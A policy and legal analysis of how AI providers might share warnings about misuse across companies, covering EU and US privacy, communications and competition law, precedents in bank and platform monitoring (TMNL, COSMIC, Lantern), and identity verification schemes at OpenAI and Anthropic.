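A could replace Lindt's email address with a code before sending the message to B. Under the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025), whether this takes the message outside the GDPR depends on what B can do with the code. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the information linking codes to names. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

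The CJEU held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, are not always personal data for everyone. They might not be personal for Deloitte, the recipient, if it could neither reverse the coding nor identify the people behind the codes by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. But if a recipient can reasonably identify those people, the data are personal for that recipient, and the transfer itself falls under data protection law.

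An ordinary hash of Lindt's email address clearly fails this test, because B can match it to its own customer. With PSI, the masked values of people who are not B's customers may not be personal data for B, because it cannot tell whose they are. But once the companies reveal a match, B knows which customer it concerns. A neutral body that compares keyed hashes might hold no personal data if it cannot obtain the key. No reported judgment appears to have applied the test to either arrangement.

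A knows who Lindt is, so the data remain personal for A, and it still needs a legal ground to prepare and send the code. According to the CJEU's press summary of *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a company's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the data are personal for that company when it collects them. A must therefore mention B, or companies like B, in its privacy notice even if those companies can't tell whom the codes refer to.

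### What the digital omnibus would change

The EU is revising these rules in a package called the digital omnibus, but has not yet changed them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the European Commission's original proposal for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped both this change and a proposed new definition of personal data.

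The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds an Article 25a based on *EDPS v SRB*. The privacy group noyb reads the same text as a substantial narrowing that would often put user IDs and IP addresses outside the GDPR. On either reading, a recipient that cannot identify anyone would be free of the GDPR, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. B would gain little from the change because it can match Lindt's hashed address to a customer.

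Another proposed article could matter more. It would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which relies on noyb's account. A provider might argue that tracing misuse is part of running an AI model, but that argument would not remove the limits on data about criminal offences. The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027.

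### American law separates the message from the account

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so A needs to check for specific prohibitions rather than find a legal ground for everything it does with Lindt's data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and some states have privacy laws with their own conditions. The most important federal limit is the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (SCA), which Congress wrote for early email services and companies that rented out computer processing.

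Where the SCA applies, A may give customer records to anyone outside government, including Lindt's name, email address and IP address and the fact that she is a customer. It may not disclose the contents of a communication to anyone unless an exception applies. Federal law defines contents to include the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so a paraphrase can count. Telling B that Lindt asked for a copy of a bank's login page would therefore reveal contents. This means A is least free to send the part of the warning that B needs to check the accusation.

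Several exceptions might allow disclosure. Lindt may have consented by accepting terms that describe such sharing, although a court could find vague terms insufficient. A may also disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. That exception suits a distillation campaign, in which the provider is the victim, better than a romance scam. If A believes in good faith that an emergency, such as a suspected poisoning, threatens death or serious injury, it may give contents to a government agency such as the police. The same exception does not let A give them to B, even if the suspect was also using B's model.

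Whether the SCA covers chatbots is unsettled. An email provider carries messages between other people, but Lindt addresses her prompts to A's own system. If A is the intended recipient, it may disclose them much as the recipient of a letter could. But a business that has a model summarise its documents is buying computer processing, and the SCA protects data sent for that purpose if the provider is not allowed to access it for anything beyond storage and processing. This part of the law might therefore cover a company's zero data retention service but not a service whose chats the company uses to train models.

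### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress has already passed a law meant to remove such doubts for attacks on computers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the federal agency CISA) lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government despite other laws. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes that provision and the Act's precedence over state law as critical to the confidence of companies that feared costly lawsuits.

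An indicator under the Act is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system or the data on it. The definition includes malicious scanning, ways of defeating a security control, and methods of tricking legitimate users into enabling an attack. A fake bank login page fits the last category, so A's warning about Lindt, including the relevant part of her prompts, could qualify. The threatened system does not have to be A's.

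Before sharing, A must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If Lindt sends the phishing emails from the address on her account, the address is directly related, but her date of birth, her payment history and the names of the people she has targeted are not.

The Act also excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Many of the known cases, such as the dating-app studio's false personas, the Kenyan political tweets and a biology request that a model refused, fall outside it because nobody attacked a computer. Distillation is less clear. Collecting answers through an ordinary account looks like a breach of terms, but using stolen API keys is an attack in its own right.

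WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) explains that the Act also authorises companies to monitor their own systems for security purposes and protects them from lawsuits over that monitoring. The Act gives similar protection to companies that share information according to its rules. Neither protection covers sharing a customer's unrelated private conversations.

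As of mid-November 2026, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force until 11 December. It was originally due to expire in September 2025 and has lapsed twice since then, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the extension passed in February changed only the expiry date. Congress passed another short extension in September. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has approved an extension through 2035 as part of a defence bill, which the Senate has not begun to debate. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns.

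### Warnings between competitors

A and B are rivals, so competition law applies as well. Both EU and US law prohibit agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. A warning about one suspected fraudster is unlikely to have that effect, because it contains no prices or business plans. The risk grows if the companies all agree to refuse anyone whom one of them reports, because this resembles a group boycott. Each company should therefore decide for itself about the customer, which is also the better course under the SCHUFA judgment.

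The closest European precedent is *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), in which the CJEU held that a shared register of borrowers does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lender supplied the information, and access is open to lenders on equal terms. An exchange among a few leading AI developers would have trouble meeting the first condition, and perhaps the third if it excluded smaller providers. Failing these conditions would not automatically make the exchange illegal, but the companies would have to justify it on its actual effects.

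In the United States, the 2015 Act exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. It does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, which is a reason for caution about any version of PSI that would show two providers all their shared customers. For threats outside the Act, companies have only general antitrust law to go by. Meserole's request to Congress for guidance makes most sense for these cases.

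### When the government becomes involved

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A can search its own logs and warn B without a warrant. But if the government directs the search, or encourages and takes part in it enough, a court may treat A as the government's agent. Prosecutors then usually cannot use the evidence. If a national sharing centre gave companies a list of names and asked them to search for those people, defendants would probably argue that the companies had acted as government agents. US law on child sexual abuse material reduces this risk by leaving companies free to decide whether to search.

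The sharing centre might count as part of the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the non-profit centre that receives reports of child abuse material was a governmental entity or agent. It also held that the centre had searched a man's email by opening more of it than his provider had examined. The SCA also bars a provider from giving the government even a customer's name unless an exception applies, though the provider could freely give that name to a competitor.

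After a company's private search, the police may repeat that search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. American courts disagree about how this rule applies to automated flags. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), one appeals court required a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched with known illegal images, because no Google employee had opened them. Another appeals court had ruled the opposite way in *United States v. Miller* (2020). In both cases, the software matched copies of images that someone at Google had already seen. A classifier's guess about a new conversation is much less certain, so the argument for requiring a warrant should be stronger.

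European law also treats reporting to the authorities differently from sharing information with a competitor. A recital of the GDPR accepts that a company may report possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases. The recital is consistent with *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* if the judgment concerns routine data collection for the police and the recital concerns single reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but it is disputed whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

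### Is the law really what prevents sharing?

Companies that want more protection can point to real obstacles. A has to assess each person separately, under rules that vary between countries, and serious breaches of the GDPR can bring fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Since A gains little from the warning, a careful lawyer has good reason to advise against sending it. Dutch banks that pooled payment data also found that they needed a specific legal basis.

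Others argue that the existing exceptions are sufficient. Companies can already exchange methods and prompt patterns that identify nobody, and European law recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan campaign shows that providers exchange leads on particular actors under current law. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the lapse of the 2015 Act in the autumn of 2025 appeared to have a limited effect on sharing. However, the lapse lasted only weeks and companies had reason to expect a renewal, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the protection ended for good.

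The second view is more convincing for a single, well-documented warning, but much weaker when each provider has only a faint suspicion, which is when records from several companies are most needed. EU law in particular makes it hard to exchange weak scores on large numbers of people, and this seems justified given the false-positive figures. The American rule on emergencies is harder to defend. Congress could let a provider show the relevant messages to another provider when someone's life is at risk, without exposing ordinary customers' chats.

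| What A shares, and with whom | Condition in the EU | Condition in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Methods or prompt patterns that identify nobody, with any provider | The GDPR does not apply | Generally allowed, without prices or business plans |
| A suspect's name or email address, with another provider | Legitimate interests, necessity and notice. Unsettled: whether a suspicion is data about an offence | The SCA allows it. Each company should decide separately what to do |
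| The suspect's prompts or a paraphrase, with another provider | As above, plus an exception for any sensitive data | Consent, protection of A's own rights or property, or a cyber threat indicator. Unsettled: whether the SCA covers chatbots |
| An automated risk score, with another provider | Real human review, or an exception to Article 22. Unsettled: whether losing an AI account is serious enough | No general ban. Unsettled: whether a score reveals contents |
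| Hashed or masked identifiers, with another provider or a neutral body | Personal data for A, and for any recipient that can identify the person. Unsettled: how this applies to PSI | No full customer lists under the 2015 Act |
| Cyber threat indicators, with another provider or the government | The GDPR still applies to personal data | Covered by the 2015 Act until 11 December 2026, after removal of unrelated personal data |
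| Records or chats, with the police | A legal duty, or a report in an individual case. Unsettled: whether a chatbot is a hosting service | A warrant or other legal process, consent, or an emergency. Unsettled: whether police may read a flagged chat that no employee has read |

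## Earlier shared monitoring by banks and online platforms

Money launderers often spread their transfers over several banks, so each bank sees only some of them. People who exploit children online may meet a child on one platform, move the conversation to another and demand money through a payment app. Banks and online platforms have each tried shared monitoring to detect such activity. Dutch banks pooled payment data from customers nobody suspected, while Singapore's banks and the large online platforms share information only once a customer or an account looks suspicious.

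### Pooled payments in the Netherlands

In 2020 five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to search their combined payments for signs of money laundering. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*, the five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, or about 27 million a day.

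Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) describes the plan for the banks to send TMNL their transaction data in encrypted form. TMNL would link the transactions to find networks and patterns. The banks would start with business accounts and later add all other payments.

In an invented example, a company with an account at Bank A pays €20,000 to each of three firms, whose accounts are at Banks B, C and D respectively. Each firm then sends the money to the same account at Bank E. Bank A sees a company paying three suppliers, and Bank E sees a company with three customers. The other banks each see one firm that receives €20,000 and spends it. Only someone with all five sets of records can see that the money split up and came back together.

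ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* explains that each bank would review its alerts from TMNL privately and decide for itself whether to report a customer to the authorities. The banks would not tell TMNL what they found, partly because of EU privacy rules and partly to avoid tipping off suspects. This would keep one bank's suspicions from spreading to the others, but would also prevent TMNL from learning which alerts were wrong. If its software mistook a family business with several branches for a money-laundering network, the banks could clear the business and still receive the same alert the next month.

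The banks' main argument for the scheme was that transactions no single bank considers unusual may point to money laundering when combined with the customer's transactions elsewhere. PrivacyWeb's *AP waarschuwt voor bancair sleepnet* quotes the chairman of the Dutch Banking Association making this argument and calling joint monitoring the only way to discover such patterns. The same argument applies to decomposition in AI misuse.

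In Project Aurora, the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested this claim on simulated payments with money-laundering schemes hidden among them. It compared monitoring by each institution alone with monitoring across a whole country and across borders. National and cross-border monitoring found more of the schemes and raised fewer false alarms.

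Aurora's researchers created the laundering schemes themselves, so they could count how many each method missed. Real banks rarely learn about laundering they missed. But simulated launderers behave only as their designers expect, and they don't change their methods when a new monitor appears. The project is therefore better evidence that pooling helps than of how much it would help a real bank. It also couldn't show how false alarms affect customers, because it involved no real customers.

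### The privacy objection and the EU regulation

The Dutch government drafted a law to give joint monitoring its own legal basis. In March 2020 the country's data protection authority objected that the intrusion was out of proportion to the aim, and advised the government not to proceed unless the objection was resolved (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). In a later position paper, the authority described the plan as mass surveillance through a "bancair sleepnet", or banking dragnet.

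The main objection was to how many people the scheme would cover. The bill included all customers' transactions except private individuals' payments under €100, according to the Dutch government comparison *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*. That exemption would have excluded most grocery shopping from monitoring, but not rent, a large donation to a political party or a bill from a private clinic. A member of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer) said in a debate that the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had also recommended dropping joint monitoring.

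The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation then superseded the Dutch bill. It is broader in that it lets businesses with anti-laundering duties share data across sectors and borders. But it limits joint monitoring to higher-risk customers and those whose risk a business needs more information to assess.

The Netherlands wanted member states to be free to allow more. According to a minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the European Commission feared that financial institutions would move to whichever country granted the widest powers. The Netherlands was the only member state that expressly asked to keep the option, and the final deal dropped it.

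O'Donoghue (2024) reports in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind down TMNL's operations because its model was incompatible with the regulation. They planned to explore a model that would comply.

The regulation excludes many of the customers for whom the banks' argument was strongest. Someone whose payments look ordinary at every bank is unlikely to count as high-risk at any of them. A scheme limited to high-risk customers can still connect existing suspects, but it will miss many people who look suspicious only when banks combine their records. AI providers that shared data only on flagged users would similarly miss many people whose misuse is visible only across providers.

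The Dutch authority has not entirely ruled out wider sharing. Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet* reports that the authority considers the law implementing the new EU rules justified only if the measures are demonstrably effective and protect privacy sufficiently. This condition is hard to meet for any scheme that needs everyone's data before anyone can show that it works. Simulated data or a small trial could provide some of the evidence first.

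### Singapore's red flags

Singapore chose a narrower scheme from the start. Its COSMIC platform lets banks exchange information about customers they suspect of financial crime. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched it in April 2024 with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. The Edge Singapore reported at the time that sharing was voluntary.

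Under the law described by MAS (2024), a bank may share a customer's information only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows objectively defined "red flags". Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* explains that a customer must show several red flags and meet a set threshold. MAS gives the criteria to the banks privately so that criminals cannot work around them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are fair.

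Banks can use COSMIC to ask another bank for information about a customer, warn it without being asked, or put the customer on a shared watch list, with each use more serious for the customer than the last. Under MAS's original proposal, described in Global Compliance News' *MAS proposes information sharing platform to prevent money laundering* (2021), a bank would list a customer only after filing a suspicious transaction report and deciding to end the relationship. Every participating bank would then have to check existing and prospective customers against the list.

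A customer has some chance to correct a mistake before this happens. The proposal summarised in Linklaters' *MAS consults on FI-FI Information-Sharing Platform for AML/CFT* requires the bank to ask the customer for an explanation, because even several red flags may have an innocent cause. For example, an importer who suddenly receives large sums from abroad could show the bank the contracts that explain the payments.

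The customer is in a weaker position once listed. A MAS spokesperson told The Straits Times that it was not advisable to tell people they were listed, since this could alert criminals. A second bank might therefore refuse a wrongly listed importer who doesn't know that the first bank had warned the second. The importer could complain to either bank, but would not know which accusation to answer.

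### Lantern

Lantern is the closest precedent among online platforms. The Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, launched it in 2023 so that companies could exchange "signals" of child sexual exploitation, such as web addresses, usernames and hashes of known abuse images. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies had enrolled by the end of 2025, including three financial institutions.

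A company may upload a signal to Lantern only after a manual review has found a breach of its child safety rules. Other participants must investigate for themselves before acting, and Lantern does not support automatic bans. In one case, Meta found someone sharing abuse material and trying to arrange meetings with children for money. Meta's signals led Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, to 18 accounts connected with suspected sales or purchases of such material. The Tech Coalition says the payments would otherwise have been hard to recognise as exploitation.

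The overall figures are harder to interpret:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Of which account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Accounts that recipients acted against | 102,082 | About 31,500 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |

The 2024 figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024 but acted against fewer than a third as many accounts, even though more companies reported results. This is possibly because they shared much less account information. Web addresses and image hashes help a company find illegal material, but they do not identify a user. The Tech Coalition also says that some signals are stale, and it wants companies to share several details about each offender to make a match more likely. Reporting results is voluntary, so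 the true totals may be higher.

Two smaller trials show how companies can use leads from others. In the first, one platform gave another the usernames that offenders were directing people to for abuse material, and the second platform took action on 73.5% of them. The rest may include both innocent users and accounts that offenders had already abandoned. In the second trial, described in the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*, technology companies sent payment firms 1,935 signals, which helped start 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals, although several signals may have concerned the same case. The payment firms could receive signals but not send any back.

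Companies must give users a way to appeal and must remove signals that no longer apply. Only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. If another company investigates and finds that the person is innocent, it can send feedback, but the signal stays available to everyone else until the company that uploaded it removes it. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, of which 453 were account information. Some had simply reached their retention limit, so the total doesn't show how many were mistakes. The Tech Coalition publishes no count of users who were wrongly flagged.

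Much of the criticism of Lantern's oversight comes from a human rights assessment that the Tech Coalition itself commissioned from the consultancy BSR. BSR recommended setting up an advisory board with varied expertise, checking quality thoroughly and, as the programme matured, exploring outside audits and access for trusted researchers. It also warned that unclear definitions could let the programme expand beyond its purpose. Every participant is expected to have people review signals, but BSR found that some had much less capacity for this than others.

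Lantern remains closed to researchers, non-governmental organisations, governments and the police, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. Senior staff of member companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, sit on the Tech Coalition's board, as its *Annual transparency report 2025* shows. The companies that exchange signals therefore help run the body that supervises the exchange. The Tech Coalition does enforce some of its rules, and one company had to leave after failing the 2024 compliance review. Direct police access could turn a company's search into a government search, which is a good reason to exclude the police. That reason doesn't apply to an independent auditor who checks a sample of signals for errors.

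### What AI providers can learn

| Scheme | What triggers sharing | Who can correct an error | What happens to someone wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMNL, as planned | No suspicion needed | Each bank, for its own customers | The bank drops the alert, but TMNL does not find out |
| COSMIC | Several red flags above a threshold | The banks, after hearing the customer's explanation | The customer may lose access to several banks without knowing about the listing |
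| Lantern | A breach found by manual review | The company that uploaded the signal | The user can appeal, but the number of mistakes is unpublished |

AI providers could adopt Lantern's rule that each company investigates before it acts. This would keep one company's mistake from automatically closing accounts elsewhere, and it would fit European limits on automated decisions. But the rule works only for a fairly small number of cases. If a provider with 100 million users received weak warnings about 1% of them, spending ten minutes on each case would occupy about 100 people for a year.

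They would also need a better way to correct errors than TMNL or Lantern offers. Each warning could carry a case number, so a company withdrawing it could notify every recipient. Recipients could be required to report when they had cleared someone, and the sender could be required to reconsider the warning within a fixed time. An outside auditor could then count the mistakes without publishing anyone's name.

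Joint monitoring is much easier for payments than for prompts because payments have a standard form. Each has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, and a transfer between two banks appears in the records of both. TMNL could follow the €20,000 in the earlier example from one account to the next. Requests to two AI providers leave no shared record, so there may be nothing to follow unless the person pastes text from one model into the other.

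Objective red flags are also easier to write for payments than for prompts. A bank can set a threshold by the size and frequency of transfers, though it still has to ask what they were for. Prompts can describe almost any task and have no comparable measure. Lantern avoids some of this difficulty because a hash can identify a known abuse image, which almost no one can legally possess. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, note that AI developers can already check material against such hashes, but they list reliably detecting harmful prompts as an open problem.

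Lantern now includes AI prompts, and companies shared 32,729 keywords and prompts through it in 2025, up from 367 the year before. These are most useful when they contain code words that few innocent people would use. AI providers have also begun to join the platforms' schemes. OpenAI is listed as a Lantern participant, and Anthropic joined GIFCT, a counter-terrorism body for online platforms, in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). These schemes offer a tested way to exchange warnings about a few grave harms, but they do not cover ordinary fraud or hacking.

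Banks also have an advantage over AI providers because they must verify who their customers are. When one Singaporean bank puts a customer on the watch list, another can check the name against identity documents it has already examined. An AI provider often has only details that a banned user can replace when signing up again, so a watch list shared by AI providers would be much easier to evade.

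## Verifying who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, such as those for banks, require a company to verify who its customers are before or while it serves them. AI providers mostly decide for themselves how much information to ask for. A chatbot account may need only an email address, while some companies ask for a passport, a selfie and evidence of security work before they let someone use a model with fewer restrictions.

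Identity checks could help against cross-provider misuse by deterring people from misusing a model or returning after a ban, even if the provider never shares the result. They could also give providers an identifier that stays the same across companies, which private matching requires. Checks help with matching only if companies collect the same details and have the right to compare them.

### From an email address to a site visit

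| Check | Cost to an honest user | What it takes to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A minute | Another address |
| Phone number | A minute, and a link to a phone contract | Another number |
| Payment card | A payment, and exclusion for people without a card | Someone else's card |
| Identity document and selfie | Several minutes, and sensitive data in a company's files | Another person's document or verified account |
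| Company registration | Paperwork, and exclusion for informal groups | A shell company |
| Stated purpose, with evidence | Days or weeks, and disclosure of confidential work | A convincing false account |
| Site visit | Days of staff time | A real organisation that hides part of its work |

Confirming an email address, phone number or card shows only that the user controls it. The people Anthropic investigated often used disposable email addresses, foreign phone numbers and fake or stolen cards to hide their identities.

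An identity document ties the account to a particular person. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the physical original, not a scan or digital version, and may also require a live selfie. The check shows who completed the verification, but not who uses the account later.

Company registration proves that a company exists, but not who controls it. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent.

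A provider can ask customers what they want to do, but the answer is worth little without evidence such as a contract or a professional certificate. A site visit could show whether a laboratory exists and does the work it describes. US export officials already visit some foreign buyers of controlled goods. No AI provider appears to make such visits, and they would be practical only for a small number of organisations.

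### Deterring misuse and recognising a customer elsewhere

Identity checks are most useful against schemes that need many accounts. In a hypothetical example, a fraudulent account costs $2 to set up with an email address and $40 with a borrowed identity. With identity checks, the 24,000 accounts in the first distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed would have cost $960,000 instead of $48,000. Someone who splits a project between two companies needs only two accounts, so their cost rises from $4 to $80. They may even feel safe using their own name if every request looks ordinary.

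An identity check can still make a ban harder to evade. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lets a person verify only one account or organisation, so someone who loses a verified account would need another person's document to qualify again. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* also predicted that the process would help OpenAI block malicious developers and tie each developer to a single organisation.

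A passport number would match customers across providers more reliably than an email address, but someone may show one provider a passport and another a driving licence, which have different numbers. Both documents contain a name and date of birth, but different people can share both. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's ten million customers have the same name, with dates of birth spread evenly over 50 years. Another person with that name would have about a 5% chance of sharing a date of birth with at least one of them.

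OpenAI and Anthropic both use an outside company, Persona, to check identity documents. Persona could in principle notice that a person one company suspects is also a customer of the other, but current terms appear to rule this out. Anthropic promises not to share identity data with anyone except its fraud prevention partners, unless the law requires it, and its contracts limit what those partners may do with the data. Anthropic also describes itself as the data controller, so under the GDPR Persona would need instructions from Anthropic, and presumably from OpenAI, before comparing their customers. The companies could change their terms, but they would then be using documents that customers handed over under the old ones.

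### Proposals aimed at cloud companies

The United States came closest to a KYC rule for AI with a proposal about companies that rent out computers. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose KYC rules for these companies because hackers were misusing their services. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024.

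Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes a proposed rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report the use of their computers to train large AI models. They would have had to collect details including each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and IP addresses. The department could have granted exemptions.

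The rule would have done little about the misuse of chatbots. It covered services on which customers run software they choose, so it probably wouldn't have applied to an ordinary ChatGPT account. It also would have required cloud companies to verify the identities of only their foreign customers, although they would have had to ask every customer for enough information to determine who was foreign.

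Commerce does not appear to have adopted the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the proposal's part on AI training, but not the 2021 order, which he had signed in his first term.

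Academic proposals have also concentrated on computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks on customers who buy enough of it to develop the most advanced models. A high threshold would exempt nearly all cloud customers, but it would also miss nearly all the misuse in the known cases, because writing phishing emails with an existing model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train one.

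Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have adopted a general KYC duty for AI providers in 2026. China has had one since January 2023, when its rules on "deep synthesis" took effect. They require services that generate text, images or audio to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity card number.

The Swedish report *AI-modeller klassas som vapen. Så drabbas svenska företag och användare*, from Dagens PS, describes a narrower American measure. It claims that a US export order in June 2026 made Anthropic close its two most advanced models to users abroad until July, and it presents Anthropic's identity checks as a consequence. That explanation is doubtful, because The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* dates the first checks to mid-April.

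### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that businesses had to provide a government-issued ID from a supported country to use OpenAI's advanced models. The company now checks people and businesses separately. For a business, it may compare the legal name, address and registration number with official records and ask what the business does.

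OpenAI applies a stricter scheme to security work. According to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026), it treats a customer's identity as further evidence about dual-use requests, so that it wrongly refuses fewer verified users. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It described KYC as a clear, objective way to avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access.

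The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals go through a document check, and OpenAI considers signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations name a contact person, describe their intended use and sign declarations. OpenAI does not approve individuals under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region.

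Anthropic's ordinary identity checks apply to fewer people than some headlines suggested. In June a spokesperson said the new privacy policy concerned a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and who could use the check to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's September report describes a harsher use, in which the company can require verification when its systems detect signs of resale or a connection from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail.

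The *Cyber Verification Program*, which Anthropic revised on 6 October 2026, has three tiers for security professionals. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

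| Scheme | Start | Who needs it | What the company collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, organisations | April 2025 | Customers who want certain models or features | Identity document, sometimes a selfie, and business records |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber (now Daybreak) | February 2026 | Security workers who want fewer restrictions | Identity and device checks, or an organisation's contact, purpose and declarations |
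| Anthropic, identity checks | April 2026 | Some flagged users, and users of certain capabilities | Original document and selfie, plus company details for a business |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Three tiers since October 2026 | Security workers who want fewer restrictions | Identity or business check and a description of the work, with more evidence for higher tiers |

Red Team Access requires much more evidence than a passport. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a recent client reference, test report or statement of work with confidential details removed. These conditions exclude newly created shell companies, but also honest firms in their first year.

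An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. This addresses permission, which Cisco Talos sometimes could not determine from recovered logs. But the confirmation is only a general assurance from the applicant, so Anthropic still may not know whether the owner of a particular server agreed to a particular test.

Verifying a business also does not identify its users. Avivah Litan, a Gartner analyst, pointed out to IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's process verified organisations, not individual users. Anthropic's cyber programme largely avoids this problem because it does not yet accept products that let a business's customers write their own prompts.

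### Stolen and resold accounts

An identity check at sign-up does not protect against someone else using the account later. The criminals who used a victim's API key for about three weeks did not have to pass any check, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the attack requests with the owners' normal traffic. If the owners had passed the strictest check, the attacks would have appeared to come from highly trusted customers.

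Stolen access also has an established market. Anthropic describes brokers who buy keys and logged-in sessions from thieves and supply them to unauthorised resellers. Google's threat researchers reported on 8 September 2026 that a group they call UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The researchers also found a server that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services.

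A buyer could obtain keys to several providers' models, each in a different victim's name. If those providers compared verified identities, the accounts the buyer was using would not match. The providers might even link one victim's genuine accounts and accuse the victim. Knowing the real owner does let a provider contact someone who can confirm that the traffic is not theirs.

Biometric Update distinguishes proving a person's identity from protecting the account afterwards, and the two trusted-access programmes now try to do both. OpenAI gave individual members until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key, a small device needed to log in. OpenAI also accepts requests to its most specialised cyber model only from internet addresses it has approved, so a thief would need more than a copied API key.

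Anthropic requires organisations in its cyber programme to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access. A seven-day limit would have cut the three-week misuse to a week at most, provided the thief could not steal the replacement key. A thief might manage this, because Anthropic also found malware that stayed on victims' computers and collected each new session.

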